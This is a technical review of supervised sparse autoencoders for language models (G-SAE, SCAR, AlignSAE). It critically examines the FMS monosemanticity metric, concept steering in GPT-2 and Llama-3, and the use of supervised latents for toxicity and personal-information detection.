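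$$\text{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

This is 1 if further comparisons add nothing. The paper describes adding latents one by one, but the short implementation that Härle and colleagues published counts levels of the tree instead. A three-level tree can hold seven comparisons.

The last step combines the parts:

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{FMS}_{\text{local}} + \text{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2}$$

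For several concepts, the final score is the average over them.

Härle and colleagues illustrate this with a large SAE for Llama3-8B that the research group EleutherAI trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens. Its best latents have an average accuracy of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79, which gives

$$0.75 \times \frac{0.10 + 0.79}{2} \approx 0.33$$

The paper reports 0.34, which differs slightly because it averages the final scores for three datasets (0.42, 0.37 and 0.24), whereas the calculation above averages the parts first and then computes the score. A local score of 0.10 means that deleting the best latent lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, so another latent is nearly as good.

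### G-SAE against unsupervised SAEs

The main comparison is between G-SAE and an unsupervised SAE of the same size, trained on the same data without the label loss. The table also includes the EleutherAI SAE. All values are FMS@1 scores.

| Concept | Unsupervised, same data | Unsupervised, EleutherAI | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
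| Personal information (24 concepts) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

G-SAE's average FMS is nearly double that of the unsupervised SAE trained on the same data. The gain is largest for personal information. For example, the username "20jey.malov" looks like the first half of an email address. In the unsupervised SAE, the best latents for usernames and for email addresses are either both active on it or both inactive, while in G-SAE only the username latent is active. The FMS for usernames is 0.68 in G-SAE and 0.26 in the unsupervised SAE. On the accuracy curves averaged over all datasets, the unsupervised SAE needs 41 latents to match G-SAE's single latent. For usernames, IP addresses and telephone numbers, it needs more than 750.

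Toxicity is a different story. The EleutherAI SAE, trained without a single toxicity label, scores higher than G-SAE. Its best latent is about as accurate (0.79 against 0.78), and deleting that latent costs it more. This is not a controlled comparison, since the EleutherAI SAE has about five times as many latents and learned from general text. But it does suggest that part of G-SAE's lead on toxicity comes from a weak opponent, an unsupervised SAE that was limited to 100 passes over a small specialised dataset. The lead on personal information holds against both. (Fine-tuning the EleutherAI SAE with the label loss raises its scores on all three datasets.)

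### The concept stays readable in other latents

The local score also shows what supervision leaves behind. Solving its formula for the accuracy of the next-best latent gives

$$a_1 = a_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FMS}_{\text{local}}$$

For toxicity in G-SAE this is $0.78 - 0.14/2 = 0.71$. The same calculation works for the other concepts.

| Concept | Best latent, unsupervised SAE | Best latent, G-SAE | Local score, G-SAE | Next-best latent, G-SAE |
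|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Personal information | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

In every row, the next-best latent in G-SAE is slightly better than the best latent in the unsupervised SAE. Training with labels added a good latent but did not remove the concept from the others, as expected from a loss that does not penalize the other latents for encoding it. After the five best latents are removed, the best remaining one still has an accuracy between 0.64 and 0.68.

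Luck does not seem to explain these numbers, although a search through 24,576 latents could turn up a fairly good one by chance. When Härle and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, accuracy was about 0.5.

The paper reports that excluding the top latent or latents from G-SAE lowers accuracy by over 20%. The average local score of 0.29 means that removing one latent lowers accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, or 17% of the original 0.86. Removing five lowers it by 19.5 points, or 23%. The paper's statement is therefore true for five latents if "20%" is a relative figure, but not for the supervised latent alone.

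These accuracies also understate how much of the concept remains in the other latents, because each measures only one latent. Härle and colleagues outline a variant of FMS that replaces the trees with support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. As written, its local step compares the best latent with a classifier trained on all the remaining latents. This test is much harder, and the local score would be negative whenever the remaining latents together beat the best one. G-SAE would probably fail it, because thousands of latents that reconstruct an activation well should also preserve most of the information a linear probe can extract from that activation.

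G-SAE's loose sparsity may contribute to the duplication. In experiments on artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues found that when an SAE is allowed to use too many latents at once, redundant ones become active and individual latents lose their specificity. Their SAE had 512 latents and worked best with about four active, so these numbers do not apply to G-SAE.

Duplicates are harmless in a toxicity filter, because the filter uses only the supervised latent, but they mean that setting that latent to zero may not remove the concept.

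### A high floor and a built-in advantage

The scale of FMS is easy to misread because useless latents do not score 0. Suppose no latent contains any information about the concept. Then $a_0 = 0.5$, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because further latents don't help. The result is

$$0.5 \times \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.25$$

The unsupervised SAE's average of 0.27 is barely above this value, although its best latents have an accuracy of 0.70. The EleutherAI SAE's 0.24 for personal information is below it, with an accuracy of 0.64. This mismatch arises because the global score is higher when further latents bring no improvement, whether the first latent was sufficient or all of them were worthless.

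The harmonic mean of the local and global scores would fix this, since it is close to zero whenever either score is. Härle and colleagues computed both versions.

| Concept | Unsupervised, arithmetic | G-SAE, arithmetic | Unsupervised, harmonic | G-SAE, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Personal information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
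| Average | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

They prefer the arithmetic mean because it gives credit for partial success and is less sensitive to noise in a score near zero. Those are fair reasons, and the ranking is the same either way. But the ratio between the two SAEs' scores is about two with the arithmetic mean and more than ten with the alternative, so the claim that G-SAE is "twice" as monosemantic means little beyond that it is more monosemantic.

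A more basic problem is that G-SAE trains a latent to predict the very labels that FMS then asks it to predict. The unsupervised SAE gets no such help. A thought experiment shows how far this goes. Take the unsupervised SAE for Shakespearean style, whose best latent has an accuracy of 0.69, and append a linear probe with an accuracy of 0.89 as one extra latent. The local score becomes $2 \times (0.89 - 0.69) = 0.40$. If the global score is 0.95, as it is for G-SAE, the total is

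$$0.89 \times \frac{0.40 + 0.95}{2} = 0.60$$

That score is higher than G-SAE's 0.57, even though nothing else in the dictionary has changed. A high FMS is therefore not enough to distinguish a better dictionary from an ordinary one with a good classifier attached.

Supervision improved the latents it was applied to but had almost no effect on how well single latents predicted other concepts. SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes a task that measures how well the best single latent predicts various concepts outside the training labels. The toxicity G-SAE scored 0.754 and its unsupervised counterpart 0.766. The scores were 0.745 and 0.738 for Shakespeare, and 0.747 and 0.740 for personal information.

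### What counts as one concept

FMS tests whether only one latent carries a concept more than it tests whether that latent has only one meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats these as separate requirements and calls the first non-redundancy.

Suppose a latent is active on every toxic text and also on every text about surgery. If none of the harmless test examples mention surgery, its accuracy is perfect and its FMS can be 1. Only a broader set of negative examples would reveal that it also responds to surgery. Härle and colleagues checked the supervised latents for personal information against one another's labels. They found weak activity between neighbouring labels, such as given names and last names, and none on unlabelled words. This is reassuring for documents of this kind, but they did not test other text.

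The breadth of the concept also affects the score. Suppose that 42% of toxic texts and no harmless ones contain a swear word. A latent that detects only swear words then has an accuracy of $0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.71$ on balanced data. If the same dictionary also has a perfect toxicity latent, that latent's local score is only $2 \times (1 - 0.71) = 0.58$ and its FMS is at most 0.79. The score drops even though each latent has a single clear meaning, because one concept is part of the other. Härle and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They suspect that toxicity scores poorly because it is a composite, and suggest dividing it into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity.

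An SAE may need several latents to represent most human concepts. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared latents with HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe words through basic units of meaning called sememes. For each sememe, they searched the layers of three language models for the single latent, and then the combination of latents, that best identified the words it applies to. Only about 1% of sememes had a single latent that matched almost perfectly. Most needed more than six latents, and sememes that apply to more words needed more. The search kept whichever combination scored highest, so the counts may be somewhat inflated. But if they are roughly right, an unsupervised SAE rarely has a single latent that matches a human concept. That would strengthen the case for supervision, and a low FMS would not necessarily mean that the SAE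 was badly trained.

Temperature, one of the curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues describe, poses a deeper problem because several latents share it. Even a latent that tracked temperature perfectly could fail the test for "mild weather", because mild values lie in the middle of its range and the root of a tree has only one threshold. The tree would need to compare the same latent with a second threshold, and the global score would count the resulting improvement as evidence that the concept is spread across latents. The number of latents seems to be the wrong measure for such concepts.

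### Scores that need no labels

FMS can score a latent only against a labelled concept. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, name this as its main limitation and propose a score based only on which latents are active together. For each pair of inputs on which a given latent is active, they divide the number of latents active on both inputs by the number active on at least one. Two inputs with ten active latents each, five of them in common, score $5/15 = 0.33$. The latent's score is the average over many pairs. The idea is that inputs that activate a latent for bird wings should also share features such as beaks and feathers. They tested the score only on image and image-text models, so its value for language models is unknown.

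Scores that reward similar inputs can also be high when an SAE has learned very little. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied an older score of this kind to satellite data. With the score of a latent that is equally active everywhere set as zero, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 83–87% as high as fully trained ones. Much of the apparent coherence therefore came from sparsity itself.

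Zhang and Wang built their alternative, DAME, for language models. One language model writes a description of a latent from its strongest examples. Another gets the description and three new passages, on which the latent has low, medium and high values, and has to rank the passages by the latent's value. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, ranking accuracy was 61.8% for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the code and 64.1% for the others. By this measure, the most influential latents were slightly less clear than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant for two of the seven SAE types.

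*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also uses labels but scores the whole dictionary. It measures how little a latent's values overlap between concepts, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they are fully separate. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations and 0.71 for an SAE with 65,000 latents. A latent that is active for only one concept gets 1, however rarely it is active, which probably inflates the scores of wide and sparse SAEs.

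None of these scores can replace FMS for someone who wants a toxicity latent. A label-free score can show that a latent is coherent, but not that it represents toxicity, since a latent for court citations could be just as coherent. Averages over a dictionary have the same drawback. Label-free tests are more useful as a supplement, to check whether a supervised latent has picked up a second meaning that the labelled data could not reveal.

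All the scores described so far also ignore the decoder. Zhang and Wang found two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M that an activity-based score would treat as unrelated. One was active on 316 tokens, for words like "the", and the other on 57, for possessives such as "whose". They were active together on only 7 tokens. Yet their decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either column to the activations changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) starts from the decoder instead. One of its three measures is how similar the embeddings are for the ten tokens that a decoder column most strongly promotes.

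*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that reliable detection is only evidence of monosemanticity. It holds that a monosemantic latent must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and that splitting it further must not improve the explanation. FMS cannot establish this causal role because it depends only on the latents' values. Replacing every decoder column with random numbers after training would leave the score unchanged.

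## Adding supervision after unsupervised training

An experimenter can test whether a latent has a causal role by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the latent's label predicts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rely on this test in *AlignSAE*, a method for tying latents to a fixed list of concepts. Its training also differs from G-SAE's. The SAE first trains without labels, so it can already reconstruct activations when supervision begins. The supervised stage then penalizes correlations between supervised latents and the rest, a remedy for duplicates that Härle and colleagues only proposed.

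The concepts are relations, meaning kinds of fact about a person, such as birth city or employer. Each relation gets one reserved latent, called a slot.

### Two stages and five losses

AlignSAE uses a ReLU to encode an activation as $z = [s;\,u]$, where the vector $s$ contains the slots and $u$ contains the free latents. The main experiment uses 6 slots and 100,000 free latents for 768-dimensional activations.

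The first stage lasts 100 passes over the data. According to the paper's appendix, it uses the reconstruction loss alone, while the main text also mentions sparsity and a weak label signal. The second stage lasts 500 passes and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

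The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{d}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |u_j|$$

where $d$ is the size of the activation and $m$ the number of free latents. The slots are exempt from the sparsity penalty. The penalty is also very weak, because it is an average over 100,000 latents. A free latent with a value of 1 adds only $10^{-8}$ to the total loss. Yang and colleagues report that much stronger penalties left too many latents permanently inactive, but with so little pressure the code may not be very sparse.

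The binding loss assigns each relation to its slot. If the question asks about relation $r$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_r}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}$$

Suppose a question asks for someone's university. The university slot has the value 4, another slot has 1, and the remaining four have 0. The fraction is $e^4/(e^4 + e + 4) = 0.89$ and the loss is 0.12. If all six slots were 0, the fraction would be 1/6 and the loss 1.79.

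This loss makes the slots compete, whereas G-SAE gives each supervised latent its own yes-or-no label. The loss depends only on the differences between slots, so raising all six values by 3 leaves it unchanged. As a result, no fixed value marks a relation as present, and a question about the weather could still make one slot the largest. That is acceptable in a dataset where every question concerns exactly one of six relations, but a toxicity filter would need an extra label for "none of these".

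The decorrelation loss is meant to keep the free latents from duplicating the slots:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}} = \sum_r \sum_j \text{cov}(s_r, u_j)^2$$

The covariance between a free latent and a slot is computed over a batch of 64 questions, and it is zero if the latent shows no overall tendency to rise or fall with the slot. If it is zero for every free latent, it is also zero for every weighted sum of them, so no linear regression on the free latents could predict the slot's value. This is a stricter condition than a high FMS, which concerns single latents. In practice the loss only encourages zero covariance, and non-linear dependence can remain. Training can also lower a covariance by shrinking the latents. The formula in the main text avoids this by using correlations.

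The answer loss is the most unusual of the five. For each relation, a small network $V_r$ receives the value of that relation's slot, a single number, and has to predict $t$, the first token of the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log P\big(t \mid V_r(s_r)\big)$$

(The main text describes a single network that takes all the slots as input and scores candidate answers.) The purpose is to make the slots informative about the answer as well as the question. But if one number has to distinguish hundreds of universities, it must take a different value for each, say 3.1 for one and 4.7 for another. A higher value then no longer means that the relation is more strongly present. Steering after training does not use the networks $V_r$.

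Yang and colleagues justify the unsupervised stage with an experiment that skips it. Without that stage, the sum of squared covariances among the free latents rose from 4.76 to 157.80, which they interpret as redundancy. But the sum also depends on the scale of the latents. Making every latent 2.4 times larger would raise it by the same factor of 33 without adding any redundancy.

### Six kinds of fact in GPT-2

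For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They generated five short biographies per person from templates. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 80,000 steps to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them, then froze the model. The SAE receives one activation per question, from the residual stream at the last token before the answer.

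Each relation has four question templates, two for training (such as "When was [name] born?") and two for testing (such as "What is [name]'s birth date?"). Slot accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct slot has the largest value, and guessing would give 0.17. At layer 6, in the middle of the model, slot accuracy was 1.00 for the training templates and 0.912 for the unseen ones. At layer 0, it was 0.23 for the training templates and 0.17 for the unseen ones. Every template ends in a question mark, and after a single block the activation at that token probably contains little information about the rest of the question.

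The unseen templates are still short, direct questions. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new paraphrases, but many were so indirect that GPT-2 could not answer them reliably, such as a question about the calendar date that marks a person's "arrival". They left these paraphrases out of the main experiments, so the 0.912 figure applies to a modest change of wording.

An ordinary linear probe on the same activations should roughly match AlignSAE's perfect slot accuracy on familiar wording. Like SCAR's label loss, the binding loss on its own would train little more than such a probe. AlignSAE adds a decoder column for each relation, trained to rebuild part of the activation.

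Yang and colleagues compared AlignSAE with an unsupervised SAE by estimating how many latents each uses for a relation. They average every latent's value over the questions about that relation, convert the averages into shares $b_k$ that sum to 1, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k b_k \log b_k\Big)$$

If ten latents have equal shares, the result is 10. Typically, the result was about 1 for AlignSAE and ranged from hundreds to thousands for the unsupervised SAE.

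That contrast probably exaggerates the difference. The formula counts latents that are active on every question, whatever the relation, and a slot with a very large value can hide many small duplicates. The unsupervised SAE was also a weak baseline. With 1,000 people, six relations and two training templates, there are at most 12,000 distinct training questions, so the SAE has about eight latents for each one. Training therefore does little to favor directions that many questions share.

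A second measure, the mutual information gap, is how much more informative the best latent is about a relation than the second-best. It was 0.173 for AlignSAE and 0.000 for the unsupervised SAE. Yang and colleagues note that a value of zero is expected without labels.

### The swap test

The swap test checks whether a slot's decoder column can change which fact the model gives. One question in the dataset is "What is Grace Wendy Rivera's work city?" At the last token, the intervention adds $\alpha$ times the university slot's decoder column to GPT-2's activation at layer 6. With $\alpha = 2$, the model answered "Florida International University", where Rivera studied according to her profile. A swap counts as successful only if the model answers with the university of the person in the question.

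The decoder column is the same for every person, so it cannot contain the name of Rivera's university. It can only change the kind of fact the later blocks look up, and GPT-2 has to supply the fact itself. The test is demanding because a successful swap must change the relation without changing the person.

Yang and colleagues describe the intervention in two ways. The version above adds a direction to the activation and leaves the original relation in place. In the other, they set the original relation's slot to 0 and the new relation's slot to $\alpha$, then replace the whole activation with the decoded result. This removes the original relation and introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. The two versions could give different success rates, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to try both.

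Success at layer 6 depends strongly on the steering strength. Yang and colleagues also sorted the failures by whether the answer was at least the right kind of fact, such as a university when the swap was to "university". Their counts imply about 1,000 trials at each strength, which gives these shares of all trials:

| Steering strength α | Correct fact | Right kind, wrong fact | Wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|
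| 1 | 54% | – | – |
| 2 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 23% | 64% | 13% |

At $\alpha = 10$ the model still gives the right kind of fact in 87% of trials, but usually not the correct one for that person. When Yang and colleagues asked where Jesse Kian Tate went to college and steered towards "major", GPT-2 answered "Geography" instead of "Physical Therapy". Strong steering seems to overwrite information about the person. The values in the middle column may be slightly too high, because an unchanged answer also counts as the right kind when both relations have cities as answers.

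The abstract gives a swap success rate of 94.8%, but the main tables give 84.7%, and no table supports the higher figure. The failure counts also support 84.7%. There were 766 failures at $\alpha = 10$, where success was 23%, which implies about 1,000 trials. The 154 failures at $\alpha = 2$ therefore correspond to a success rate of about 85%. So 84.7% is the figure to use, though even that is the best result from a range of strengths.

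### When detection and control come apart

In AlignSAE, as in SCAR and G-SAE, only the reconstruction loss trains the decoder columns, so a slot can detect its relation well but have a decoder column that is useless for steering.

This seems to have happened when Yang and colleagues trained without the decorrelation loss. Slot accuracy was still about 0.69, four times chance, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. The free latents probably carried the relation and left little for the slot's column to add. If so, the decorrelation loss improves steering without acting on the decoder directly, by making the free latents less able to reconstruct the relation so that the slot has to do it.

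Removing the answer loss had nearly the opposite effect. Slot accuracy fell to near chance, yet swaps succeeded 72% of the time at $\alpha = 100$. The low slot accuracy is puzzling because the binding loss still trains the slots to identify the relation. The slots may have responded to their relations but on different scales. For example, if the university slot varies between 5 and 6 and the other five vary between 0 and 1, with each reaching its higher value only for its own relation, the university slot is always the largest. Slot accuracy is then 1/6 even though every slot tracks its relation perfectly. This shows how the result is possible, but the binding loss should correct such a mismatch, so the cause remains unclear.

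The intervention multiplies a column by $\alpha$. Columns have no fixed length, so a shorter one needs a larger $\alpha$ for an intervention of the same size. Needing $\alpha = 100$ instead of 2 therefore does not by itself mean that the columns point in worse directions.

Detection and control can therefore fail separately. Of these two reduced versions, the one with higher slot accuracy can hardly steer. The experiment weakens the case for using detection scores such as FMS to select a latent for steering, although it covers only one small model and one task.

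The two abilities diverge on two-step questions, even when all the losses are used. Yang and colleagues used 20 relations between people and 8,000 questions, half of them for training. A typical question is "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" GPT-2, newly fine-tuned for this task, has to name first Dominic, who reports to Avery, and then Gerald, Dominic's friend. The slots should indicate "reports to" at the first name and "friend of" at the second.

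They did so with an accuracy of 100%, but AlignSAE succeeded in at best 7.86% of swaps, at a strength of about 50, compared with between 1.5% and 2.7% for the unsupervised SAE. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the narrow intervention, which changes one token's activation at one layer, so later blocks can still use attention to retrieve information about the original relation from earlier tokens. This explanation is plausible, and interventions at several positions and layers, which they propose as future work, would test it.

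### How far the GPT-2 results reach

Yang and colleagues also looked for side effects by steering the fine-tuned model as it continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". Continuations began with a date when steered towards "birth date" and with a city when steered towards "work city", then went on as ordinary biographical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 70 continuations for steering success and fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. For the six relations, steering success averaged 3.9, and fluency was 2.0 without steering and 2.0 to 2.1 with it.

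These ratings cannot show that steering is harmless, because coherence was already 1.0 without steering, the lowest possible score. GPT-2 had come to write biographies whatever the prompt, and Yang and colleagues accept that general benchmarks would be of little use for evaluating it.

Their perplexity results are also hard to interpret. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its best possible value is 1. They report that steering towards the correct relation lowers perplexity by more than five orders of magnitude, and give a value of about 3,438. If that is the value before steering, the reduction is impossible, because the result would be below 1. If it is the value after steering, perplexity started above 300 million, whereas choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only 50,257.

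The main limitation is that the model, the data and the SAE were closely matched. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same relations they later searched for, using questions from a few templates, each with a single correct relation. These conditions probably give each relation an unusually clean direction. A further test used more relations, 91, but the same kind of templated data. There is no comparable table of facts for toxicity in a general-purpose model, so an output can't be checked by looking up a name.

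### Supervising an existing Llama-3 SAE

AlignSAE runs both of its stages on the same small dataset. A more practical use of late supervision would be to take a public SAE that was expensive to train on general text and add a label loss for the concept someone needs. Härle and colleagues tried this with EleutherAI's large SAE for Llama3-8B, the one used as a comparison for FMS. They fine-tuned it with G-SAE's losses on a few million tokens, compared with the 8.5 billion they report for its original training.

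The results below are for 100 passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The cross-entropy score measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means no loss of quality, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros.

| | Shakespearean style | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best latent, before → after | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.76 |
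| FMS@1, before → after | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy score, before → after | 0.991 → 0.977 | 0.991 → 0.976 | 0.991 → 0.897 |
| Reconstruction error, before → after | 0.002 → 0.003 | 0.002 → 0.003 | 0.002 → 0.008 |

The paper's main table labels the "before" values "pretraining", and its caption describes them as the result of applying G-SAE during pretraining. But they are identical to the appendix's values for the SAE before any supervision. The table therefore compares an SAE with and without fine-tuning, and does not show whether labels work better during pretraining or after it.

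Härle and colleagues say that fine-tuning leaves the SAE's general performance comparable. That is fair for style and toxicity, but for personal information the share of predictive quality lost to reconstruction grew from 0.9% to 10.3%. Stopping after 25 passes reduced that loss to 5.0% and kept most of the improvement in FMS, which reached 0.31. On toxicity, the score was slightly higher after 25 passes than after 100. Long fine-tuning on a narrow dataset seems to bring little further improvement and can damage the dictionary.

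The scores also show where the improvement occurred, because the accuracy of the next-best latent can be derived from the local part of FMS, as it was for the G-SAEs trained from scratch.

| Next-best latent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Personal information | 0.62 | 0.72 |

For style and toxicity, fine-tuning produced a better latent and left the next-best one about as informative as before. For personal information, the next-best latent improved almost as much as the best one. This may be because the 24 labels are related, so a latent trained on last names, for example, also helps identify first names. The label loss did not remove the concept from the rest of the dictionary in any of the three cases. Härle and colleagues did not add a decorrelation loss here, and AlignSAE's ablation suggests that one might matter more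 for steering than for these scores.

An existing SAE can also be adapted without fine-tuning every weight. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni (2026) removes latents of little use and adds a small set tied to chosen concepts, though the method is for vision-language and image-generation models.

On toxicity, the EleutherAI SAE was ahead of the G-SAEs trained from scratch even before it was fine-tuned with labels, and fine-tuning widens its lead to 0.49 against 0.37. The fine-tuned SAE still trails them on style (0.46 against 0.57) and personal information (0.33 against 0.62).

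None of these differences can be attributed to the timing of the labels. G-SAE used activations from block 11 for toxicity, whereas Härle and colleagues do not name the layer of the pretrained SAE. It comes from EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* collection. According to the collection's description, only the SAE for layer 24 finished training on all 8.5 billion tokens. The others are early checkpoints, and EleutherAI's file list includes one for layer 11. If Härle and colleagues used layer 24, as their token count suggests, the two SAEs used activations from different layers. If they used layer 11, the pretrained SAE had not finished training. In either case, the two SAEs also differ in size and training text. A fair test would train two SAEs with the same layer and width on the same general text, one with the label loss from the start and one without it, and then fine-tune the second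 with the same labels.

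## Detecting concepts with a supervised latent

Whether labels are introduced at the start of training or later, the resulting SAE represents the chosen concept with a known latent. To detect the concept in new text, one reads that latent and decides which values count as a detection.

### From a text to a verdict

To check a text for toxicity with G-SAE, a user runs it through Llama3-8B as far as block 11, which gives one activation per token. The encoder turns each activation into a code, and the first entry of the code is the token's toxicity score. Detection uses only the encoder, so reconstruction errors never reach the language model. In SCAR, the reconstruction replaces the feed-forward output even during detection, although Härle and colleagues saw little effect on standard benchmarks.

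Reading the latent takes little compute. SCAR's score is the encoder output $h_0$, computed from one encoder row of 4,096 weights. G-SAE's latent counts only if it is among the 2,048 largest, so the detector has to compute all 24,576 encoder outputs. That takes about 100 million multiplications per token, roughly 4% of the work of running the language model up to block 11.

The user then needs a rule for combining the token values into one score, and a threshold for that score. The threshold should be chosen on labelled examples that were not used in training. Suppose five tokens have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The maximum is 0.9, so a rule that uses it flags the text. Rules that use the mean, 0.32, or the last token's value, 0.1, do not flag it.

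The maximum token score catches a single slur, but it produces more false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of being flagged. The mean score avoids this but can dilute one threat in a long email. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) bases detection on the highest of a concept's token scores, the tail of their distribution. For latents of unsupervised SAEs, its results were similar whatever fraction of scores counted as the tail. Härle and colleagues describe detection for the current token but don't specify a rule for whole texts.

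The steps are the same with an unsupervised SAE, except that someone first has to find the latent. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that this search uses the same labelled data as their training, so supervision doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. It also saves little computing, since the search takes one pass over the labelled texts and G-SAE's training takes 100. The case for using a supervised latent as a detector therefore depends on whether it detects the concept better than one found by searching.

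### SCAR on toxicity, safety and style

SCAR (Härle et al.) plots the supervised latent's value against the labels of four datasets, and does the same for the best latent of an unsupervised SAE trained on the same data. The labels were toxicity scores for RealToxicityPrompts and ToxicChat, a majority vote of five safety labels for Aegis, and original or modern English for Shakespeare.

SCAR's latent rose with the label in all four datasets, while the unsupervised latent changed only slightly, and on the Shakespeare data it moved in the wrong direction. The small size of the change is a bigger weakness than its direction, because a latent that is reliably lower on Shakespearean lines can still detect them once the user flips its sign.

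Härle and colleagues also counted how many nodes a decision tree needs to reach an F1 of 0.9 when it can use every latent. SCAR needed up to 98% fewer nodes than the unsupervised SAE, which shows that SCAR's supervised latent alone separates most of the examples. But they describe fitting the trees to the test dataset, and a tree with enough nodes can reach a high F1 by memorising examples. Some of the unsupervised SAE's nodes may therefore come from memorisation, which makes 98% a poor estimate of how much better SCAR would detect toxicity in new text.

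Härle and colleagues tested transfer on ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations that they had not used for training. The activation of the latent trained on RealToxicityPrompts still rose with toxicity, and the tree still needed few nodes. This is good evidence that the latent learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

The test has two limits. The toxicity scores for both datasets come from Perspective API, an automatic classifier, so the plot shows that the latent still agrees with Perspective on a new kind of text, but not whether it agrees with people. The trees were also fitted to ToxicChat itself, so the threshold could differ from the one used on the first dataset. A filter in use has to keep its original threshold, which may no longer work if the latent's values all shift up or down on new texts, even if the latent still ranks those texts well.

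### G-SAE on 26 concepts

G-SAE extends the comparison to 26 concepts. Each of its supervised latents was the best single predictor of its concept. Their average accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the best unsupervised latents.

Härle and colleagues also report a rank-biserial correlation, which needs no threshold. Take one example with the concept and one without it, at random. The correlation is the probability that the first has the higher value minus the probability that the second does:

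$$r = P(\text{with} > \text{without}) - P(\text{with} < \text{without})$$

The average $r$ was 0.59 for G-SAE and 0.18 for the unsupervised SAE. If ties count as half a win, the example with the concept wins $(1+r)/2$ of such comparisons, or about 80% for G-SAE and 59% for the unsupervised SAE. Both shares are lower than expected from the accuracies of 0.86 and 0.70, so Härle and colleagues may have averaged the two measures over different examples or concepts.

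The paper shows seven excerpts with personal information marked token by token, including a comment thread full of usernames, an email and several database records. G-SAE's accuracy on them ranges from 0.90 to 0.98, and the unsupervised SAE's from 0.63 to 0.82. In the excerpt where the unsupervised SAE scored 0.66, about 70% of the tokens are ordinary words and punctuation, so if accuracy is the share of tokens labelled correctly, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored slightly higher.

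Related kinds of personal information are harder to separate, because the latents for first and last names are weakly active on each other's words. This overlap matters when removing only last names, but not when removing all names. The published values are averages, so they don't show whether the first-name latent is slightly active on every last name or fully active on a few. A high enough threshold would prevent errors in the first case, but in the second the latent would misclassify those few names at any useful threshold.

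G-SAE's accuracy of 0.78 on toxicity is less useful than the comparison with an unsupervised SAE suggests. If this accuracy holds for whole texts, the error rate is the same for toxic and harmless messages, and 100 of 10,000 messages are toxic, the detector would flag 78 toxic messages and 2,178 harmless ones. Only about 3% of the flagged messages would be toxic. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the toxic messages. The detector could sort messages for human review, but it is too inaccurate to block them on its own.

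### The missing linear probe

All these comparisons are with SAEs trained without labels. They are a fair test of whether the label loss does anything, but they give little evidence about whether the supervised latent is worth using as a detector. Someone with labelled texts could train a linear probe on the same activations in minutes, and Härle and colleagues did not test one in either paper.

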